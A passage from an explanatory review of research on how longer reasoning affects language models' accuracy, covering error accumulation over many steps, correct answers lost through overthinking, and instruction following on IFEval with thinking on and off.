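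They then trained the same model with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. It learned to finish within that limit, and its accuracy did not improve further when they later allowed more tokens. Inserting "Wait" to make it continue added about 2,600 tokens per answer but did not raise its AIME accuracy at the 64,000-token limit. A model's response to extra reasoning depends partly on the reasoning lengths used in its training.

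### Accumulating errors and limits of attention

The simplest explanation for the decline is that the small risk of error at each step adds up, as in the calculation for book titles. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) argues that the risk also grows from one step to the next, because the model's attention spreads over more text and the current state of the problem becomes harder to pick out.

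They tested this on puzzles in which a model reorders up to 16 items by swapping neighbours. If ε₀ is the risk at the start and *g* is the amount added at each step, the chance of *m* steps without an error is at most:

exp(−*m*ε₀ − *g* *m*(*m* + 1)/2)

The bound for GPT-4o uses ε₀ = 0.02 and *g* = 0.001. The table compares it with a constant risk of 0.02, calculated from the same formula with *g* = 0.

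| Steps | Constant risk | Growing risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 77% |
| 20 | 67% | 54% |
| 30 | 55% | 34% |
| 50 | 37% | 10% |

GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 swaps and 34% of those that needed 30. The last column matches these results because the researchers fitted the numbers to them. However, a statistical test favoured a growing risk over a constant one. Across 12 models, accuracy fell to 50% at 19 to 31 swaps.

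The evidence that attention causes the growth in risk is weaker. In five open models, accuracy fell as attention became more spread out, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.74. But accuracy and spread both change as a puzzle gets longer, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Guo and colleagues estimate that the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the growth in risk. They attribute the rest to weakening attention to key tokens, which they did not measure.

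They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 solutions of ideal length, and accuracy on the longer puzzles rose by only 0.9 points. They take this as a sign of a built-in limit, but a test of one small model on one training set cannot rule out that a better training method would work.

Both accounts allow for models that stay accurate beyond a few dozen steps. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of 16 models stayed at or near perfect accuracy on chains of up to 64 steps, and all five that gave short direct answers were still perfect at 128. The recent models described earlier, which followed chains of about 300 links, also went far beyond Guo and colleagues' range. The kind of step also matters, because a model has less to keep track of when each step names the next item than when it must update the order of 16 items.

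The biological sequences in Hou and colleagues' experiment also differ from the puzzles in that they all had 20 units, however long the model reasoned, and an error in one letter need not affect the others. Harder puzzles involve longer reasoning, and one wrong swap makes everything after it wrong. The extra steps on the sequences were mostly rechecks, which can correct mistakes as well as introduce them.

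Rechecking can lower accuracy even when the risk of error per recheck stays the same. Suppose each recheck spoils a right answer with probability *a* and corrects a wrong one with probability *b*. Accuracy then moves towards *b*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 10% and *b* is 20%, this limit is 67%, so a model that starts at 80% gets worse with each recheck, while one that starts at 50% gets better. Accumulating errors can therefore explain the fall without any weakening of attention. The miscopied RNA sequence fits both explanations, since a model could lose its place by chance or because its attention had spread too far.

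Ghosal and colleagues offer a statistical explanation, in which longer reasoning makes a model's answers more varied. They treat answers as points on a line. If *D* is the distance from the model's average answer to the right one, *s* is the spread of its answers and *w* is the width of the range that earns credit, the expected score is proportional to:

exp(−*D*² / 2(*s*² + *w*²)) / √(*s*² + *w*²)

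As *s* grows, the score rises until *s*² + *w*² equals *D*² and then falls. Some variety helps a model whose usual answer is wrong, but too much scatters its answers. In one distilled model, answers did become more varied with each "Wait". This account doesn't explain why, and the cause could be accumulating errors, weaker attention or both.

They recommend taking the most common of several separate answers, as Xu and Ma do for letter counts. With 16,000 tokens in total, this was up to 22% more accurate than extending a single answer.

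### Finding where a right answer is lost

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, developed a way to find where in its reasoning a model first reaches the right answer. They let the model finish, then split its reasoning at the line breaks. They go back to each break in turn and add a sentence saying that the model has found the answer, followed by the start of a final-answer line, which the model completes. They also do this before the first line, to test whether the model can answer without reasoning. A second model extracts the answers for scoring.

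They call a case harmful overthinking if a forced answer is right at some point but the final answer is wrong. If both are right, the reasoning after the first correct forced answer was merely unnecessary. They mainly used questions about images, but also tested two models on text alone, using AIME problems and GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The figures are percentages of questions.

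| Model and test | Right with no reasoning | Right at the end | Right at some point | Right, then lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| Intern-S1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 | 20.3 |
| Intern-S1, AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 33.3 |

Here the models set the length of their own reasoning, so "Wait" cannot have caused the losses. Qwen3 had reached the correct answer at some point in its reasoning on about four-fifths of the AIME questions it finally got wrong.

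Some of these right answers may have been lucky. Qwen3's reasoning on GPQA had about 125 steps, and each step gave the model another chance to pick the right option. With four options, even five independent guesses would include the right one 76% of the time. Luck is a poorer explanation for AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Caldarella and colleagues also found more losses on open questions than on multiple-choice ones, the opposite of what lucky guesses would produce.

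A user could not obtain the accuracy in the "right at some point" column, because finding the best place to stop requires the answer key. When the researchers stopped the image models as soon as the forced answer had stayed the same for five steps, average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, because some of the later reasoning had been correcting mistakes.

Nobody has yet applied this method to SubTokenTest, but string conversion would suit it. There are about a trillion DNA sequences of 20 letters, so a model will almost never write the right one by luck. A program could also check every complete sequence in the reasoning without forcing the model to answer. Researchers could then compare how often the model loses a correct sequence before its natural stopping point with how often it does so after an inserted "Wait". The difference would show how much of the decline comes from forcing the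 model to continue.

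## Obeying instructions about letter case and word counts

The earlier tasks required a number, a yes or no, or a short string, but an instruction to write an essay in lower case applies to every word of a long answer. A model that has no trouble with letters could still break this rule, because it has to keep following the rule while writing about something else.

### Rules a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts that each combine a writing request with one to three rules. There are 25 types of rule, such as a minimum number of words, no capital letters, no commas or an exact closing phrase. *M-IFEval* (2025), which extends the test to other languages, counts 305 IFEval prompts with one rule, 179 with two and 57 with three, for a total of 834 rules.

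One prompt asks for a week's itinerary for a trip to the United States and sets three rules. Suppose a model writes 180 words in capitals, with 20 c's, but leaves "km" in lower case. The program would score the answer like this:

| Rule | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 164 words | 180 words | Pass |
| The letter c at least five times | 20 times | Pass |
| Everything in capital letters | "km" in lower case | Fail |

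A model that follows two of a prompt's three rules gets two-thirds of the marks if researchers score each rule separately, but none if they score the prompt as a whole, because the answer must then follow every rule.

Scoring can also be strict, which means checking the answer as written, or loose. Loose scoring also checks versions with the bold and italic markers, the first line or the last line removed, in every combination, and accepts the answer if any version passes. A lower-case text can then pass despite an opening line such as "Sure, here it is:". But an answer that exceeds a word limit can also wrongly pass, because deleting a line makes it shorter.

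Some of the rules are easier than they look. An English text of 164 words will normally contain far more than five c's, so a model can follow that rule without counting. Another prompt requires fewer than six i's, which is much harder.

In November 2023, GPT-4 followed every rule in 76.9% of the prompts under strict scoring. Rules about letter case have since become easy for many models. *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models* (2025) left out all-capitals and all-lower-case rules because models often scored 90% to 100% on them. Some developers also train models with the IFEval program itself. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025) describes a model that was rewarded only when the program found that its response followed every rule in a prompt. A high score may therefore partly reflect practice on these types of rule.

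### Accuracy with and without steps

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on IFEval and on ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 longer instructions whose rules can depend on one another. They compared the models' ordinary answers with their answers when asked to reason step by step, and used loose scoring for each IFEval rule.

Reasoning step by step lowered accuracy on IFEval for 13 of the 14 models compared in this way, and on ComplexBench for all 14. Only Mixtral 8x7B improved on IFEval, from 53.0% to 56.4%. The largest IFEval drop was for Llama 3 8B, from 75.2% to 59.0%. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each lost about seven points, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 0.4, or about three rules out of 834.

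The researchers then read the answers to all 541 IFEval prompts and more than 1,000 ComplexBench prompts, and described four recurring patterns. Reasoning step by step helped models produce a required format, such as valid JSON (a standard data format) or an answer in quotation marks. It also helped them meet unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times or writing exactly 15 words in capitals.

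In some harmful cases, a model planned the content but neglected a simple rule, exceeding a word limit or using capitals in a lower-case text. In others, it added something meant to help that broke a rule, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language. Li, Yu and colleagues do not report how often each pattern occurred.

### Two answers in detail

Two of their printed examples, both from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, concern instructions about punctuation and an exact ending. A single wrong character can violate such instructions, just as it can violate one about letter case.

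In the first example, the prompt asked for a hotel advertisement without commas. Its last sentence, which began "Before saying anything or giving your answer, please repeat", told the model to repeat the whole request above. The direct answer repeated the request without that sentence, then gave an advertisement without commas, and passed both rules. With thinking on, the model repeated the last sentence too, and its comma made the answer fail even though the advertisement had no commas.

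Li, Yu and colleagues suggest that reasoning distracted the model from the comma rule, but that rule appears twice in the written reasoning. The model more likely misidentified the text it had to repeat, or failed to account for the comma that an exact copy would include.

In the second example, by contrast, the model did better with thinking on. The prompt asked for a cover letter ending exactly with "Call me at 631-481-4867". The direct answer failed because it had a full stop after the number. With thinking on, the model wrote in its reasoning that the number should be the last text, with no signature after it, and then left out the full stop in its answer. The reasoning did not mention punctuation, so the reminder about the ending may have been enough, or the difference may have been luck.

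A third example raises a doubt about the scoring. The prompt asked for a haiku in Italian without commas. The haiku the model wrote after reasoning had none, but Li, Yu and colleagues marked it as breaking the comma rule because the reasoning contained commas, although they say elsewhere that they scored only the answer. The same haiku passed the Italian-only rule even though the reasoning was in English, so the scoring program seems to have treated the reasoning inconsistently.

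If some scores did include the reasoning, part of the harm comes from the scoring, because ordinary prose almost always contains commas and capital letters. *ReasonIF* (2025) gives models rules for the reasoning itself to examine a separate question, whether a rule should cover the reasoning. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 broke a word limit on its reasoning but still gave the right answer.

### Thinking on and off, rule by rule

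*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) compares each model with and without thinking and removes the reasoning before scoring, as Larni and colleagues did with palindromes. The main tests used five Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and strict scoring. Thinking lowered the share of prompts answered fully correctly in all five, but only by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. The effect varied more across individual types of rule.

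| Rule | With thinking on |
|---|---|
| Number of words | Better |
| How often a letter appears | Better |
| All capitals | Worse |
| All lower case | Worse |
| No commas | Worse |
| Number of words in capitals | No stable change |

The paper plots the size of each change but gives figures only for groups of rules. It calls five types "Planning" rules, including word counts and letter frequency, because they concern a total or structure across the whole answer. Thinking raised their pass rate by 5.3 points. Nine types, including the two letter-case rules and the comma rule, are "Precision" rules, which one wrong character or word can break. Their pass rate fell by 8.5 points. The pass rate for the other 11 types rose by only 0.6 points.

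Senthil Kumar chose these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the groups were bound to differ in those models. A better test was to apply the same groups to four models from another family, Tencent's Hunyuan. In all four, compliance with Planning rules rose by 10.6 to 20.1 points and compliance with Precision rules fell by 5.3 to 9.6 points. This supports the split between the groups, but it doesn't show that every rule changes in the same direction as its group.

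Hunyuan-7B shows how an average can hide opposite changes:

| Hunyuan-7B | Change with thinking on |
|---|---|
| Planning rules | +10.6 |
| Precision rules | −9.2 |
| Other rules | +1.6 |
| All rules together | −0.1 |

The model followed every rule in 63.4% of prompts in both modes. Yet nearly a quarter of the prompts had different results in the two modes, with about as many changing from fail to pass as from pass to fail. Someone who needs text in lower case and someone who needs at least 300 words would want different modes, even though the overall score is the same for both.

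### How firm the differences are

McNemar's test, which Larni and colleagues used on palindromes, can check whether the small overall drops are significant. Qwen3 1.7B had the largest drop, and its published percentages imply that thinking corrected about 45 responses and made about 64 correct ones wrong. That gives χ² = 18²/109 ≈ 3.0, below the usual threshold of 3.84. None of the five Qwen3 drops is significant by itself, although all five are in the same direction.

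Even with thinking off, some prompts would probably also change between pass and fail if the request were trivially reworded. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how many of the changes are due to thinking.

An activation-patching experiment adds to this doubt. Senthil Kumar took cases in which the model followed a rule in only one mode, copied activations from when it read the prompt in that mode into a run in the other mode, and had it write a new answer. In 52% of the Precision cases and 31% of the Planning cases, at least one patch led the model to follow the rule. Senthil Kumar suggests that Precision failures depend more on how the model processes the prompt, and that Planning rules depend more on the reasoning itself.

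However, the printed prompts for the two modes are identical until the end, where the thinking-off version adds an empty thinking block. In these models, the activity at a token depends only on that token and those before it. The patches covered only the positions that both prompts share, so they should have replaced numbers with the same numbers, apart from rounding. The results also hardly depended on whether the patch replaced the attention output or the MLP output. The answers may therefore have been restored mainly because many results change when the model runs again.

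Answer length probably matters too, because a longer text has more places for a stray capital or comma. The typical answer was about the same length with and without thinking, except in the smallest model, but thinking occasionally produced a much longer one. If a model keeps a 150-word answer in lower case 90% of the time, with the same small risk at each word, it would keep a 220-word answer in lower case 0.9^(220/150), or about 86%, of the time.

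When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers of similar length, the drop on Precision rules shrank from 8.5 points to between 1.6 and 2.3. This does not prove that length caused the rest of the drop, because breaking a rule can itself make an answer shorter. For example, a model that forgets to repeat the request gives a shorter answer, and the comparison would leave that failure out.

### Whether the model loses track of the rule

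Reasoning puts text between the instruction and the answer, so the instruction may have less influence by the time the model writes the answer. Li, Yu and colleagues looked for this in the attention mechanism of two small models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. GPT-4o first marked the words in each prompt that stated a rule. As the model wrote each token of its answer, the researchers measured the average attention weight on the marked tokens, then averaged this over the answer:

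*drop in attention* = (average weight in the direct answer) − (average weight in the answer after reasoning)

The drop was above zero in most cases. On average, it was larger when reasoning steps had made the answer worse than when they had improved it, especially in early and middle layers.

Some of this drop is unavoidable. The attention weights at each step add up to one, so adding reasoning spreads them over more tokens. If a model spread its attention evenly over 100 earlier tokens, each would get 1%. After another 200 tokens of reasoning, each would get 0.33%, so the rule would lose attention only because there were more tokens. The measure also counts only attention to the rule in the original prompt, so it may miss attention to a copy of the rule in the model's reasoning.

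The comparison between better and worse answers is more informative. If longer reasoning had caused the larger drop in the worse answers, it should also have come with more failures, but Li, Yu and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between reasoning length and failure. This also counts against the simple explanation that the model forgets a rule because the rule is far back in the text.

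*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence for forgetting. The researchers added rules, such as writing entirely in lower case, to 420 mathematics problems and tested 23 reasoning models. The best model followed all the rules in only 50.7% of its answers. Models followed the rules less often when their reasoning was longer, but this could be because harder problems need more reasoning. However, when the researchers repeated the rules after the reasoning, the models followed them more often, although they solved fewer problems. Distance from the rule therefore probably contributes to these failures, at least after the long reasoning that mathematics requires.

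Other failures happen even when the rule appears in the reasoning. One IFEval prompt asks for two poems with at least 300 words in total. Qwen3 1.7B planned at least 150 words for each, but wrote 247 in all and ended with the note "Word count: 300". The plan was sensible, but the model kept no running count while writing, so it could not tell when it had reached the target.

Another prompt asks for a form to evaluate an employee called Clarissa, with fewer than six i's. Qwen3 4B spent most of its reasoning on the letter i. It found one in "teamwork" and none in "reliability", so it had the same trouble with spelling as models that miscount letters in a word. It also based its final total only on the headings. It wrote in its answer that there were five i's, but there were 69, including six in the title and the first three section headings.

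The letter and word rules therefore resemble the earlier counting tasks, and written steps seem to help on average for the same reason. An instruction to write in lower case instead requires the model to choose the lower-case token repeatedly, including at the start of sentences and in names, where ordinary writing has a capital. It does not require counting or spelling. With book titles, the steps dealt with the case of each word, so a wrong step could lead directly to a wrong letter. With the lower-case instruction, the steps are mostly about content, and the case errors arise while the model writes the answer.

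The style of the reasoning may also contribute to those errors. Models usually reason in ordinary sentences with capitals and commas, and text tends to continue in the same style. A direct answer has no such passage just before it. None of these studies tested this explanation, but an easy test would be to rewrite the same reasoning in lower case before the model answers. If the model then kept to lower case more often, the style of the reasoning would be part of the cause. Replacing the reasoning with unrelated lower-case text of the same length would show how much harm the distance between the instruction and the answer does by itself.

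### Choosing when to reason

Li, Yu and colleagues tried four remedies: adding four corrected examples to the prompt, having the model check and revise the answer it gave after reasoning, letting the model decide whether to reason, and training a separate classifier to make that decision. The table shows the percentage of IFEval rules followed.

| Model | Direct | With steps | Examples | Self-check | Model decides | Classifier decides |
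|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 44.5 | 84.3 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 32.0 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 55.1 |

The examples helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by almost 33 points. Self-checking improved 11 of 14 models on IFEval compared with step-by-step reasoning alone, and it raised Qwen2.5 7B well above its score when answering directly. However, it made the smallest general-purpose models worse and lowered accuracy for 10 of 14 models on ComplexBench. It also requires the model to answer twice, and the researchers did not test whether checking a direct answer would work even better.

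Models allowed to choose whether to reason step by step often did so unnecessarily. The two Llama models in the table scored exactly the same as when made to reason step by step, which suggests that they nearly always chose to reason. Mixtral scored 20 points lower than when it answered directly. Its choices would have to be remarkably bad to cause that drop, so the cause may instead be a fault in the format of its answers.

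The classifier was the most consistent remedy. Li, Yu and colleagues trained one for each model on half of the prompts, labelled by whether reasoning in steps had improved the answer, and tested it on the other half. It recovered much of the loss, including 10.7 of the 16.2 points that Llama 3 8B had lost by reasoning in steps. But most models did better when they answered every prompt directly. The classifiers' accuracy, typically 75% to 92%, is hard to judge. If steps improved only one answer in ten, a classifier that always predicted no improvement would be right 90% of the time.

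The benefit of choosing when to reason depends on how often reasoning helps. In *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026), a controller that reasoned only when needed answered 84.4% of 768 decision questions correctly, compared with 71.0% for direct answers. Reasoning on every question, up to a limit of 1,024 tokens, reached 85.6% but took nearly twice as long, so the controller's choices mainly saved time. *Ada-RS* (2026) trains the model itself to reason less often when it uses software tools, while maintaining accuracy.

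Telling a model not to reason may not be enough, because it can disobey that instruction too. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) describes models that keep reasoning in their visible answers after being asked to stop. A software switch that turns off reasoning controls this more directly, but it still depends on how the developers trained the model.

When a program can check the rules, a user can generate one answer with thinking on and another with thinking off, then keep one that passes, without having to predict which mode will work. Qwen3 14B followed all the rules on 76.5% of IFEval prompts with thinking off, and on another 4.8% only with thinking on. Keeping whichever answer passed would therefore have raised the total to 81.3%, but this would have required running the model twice.
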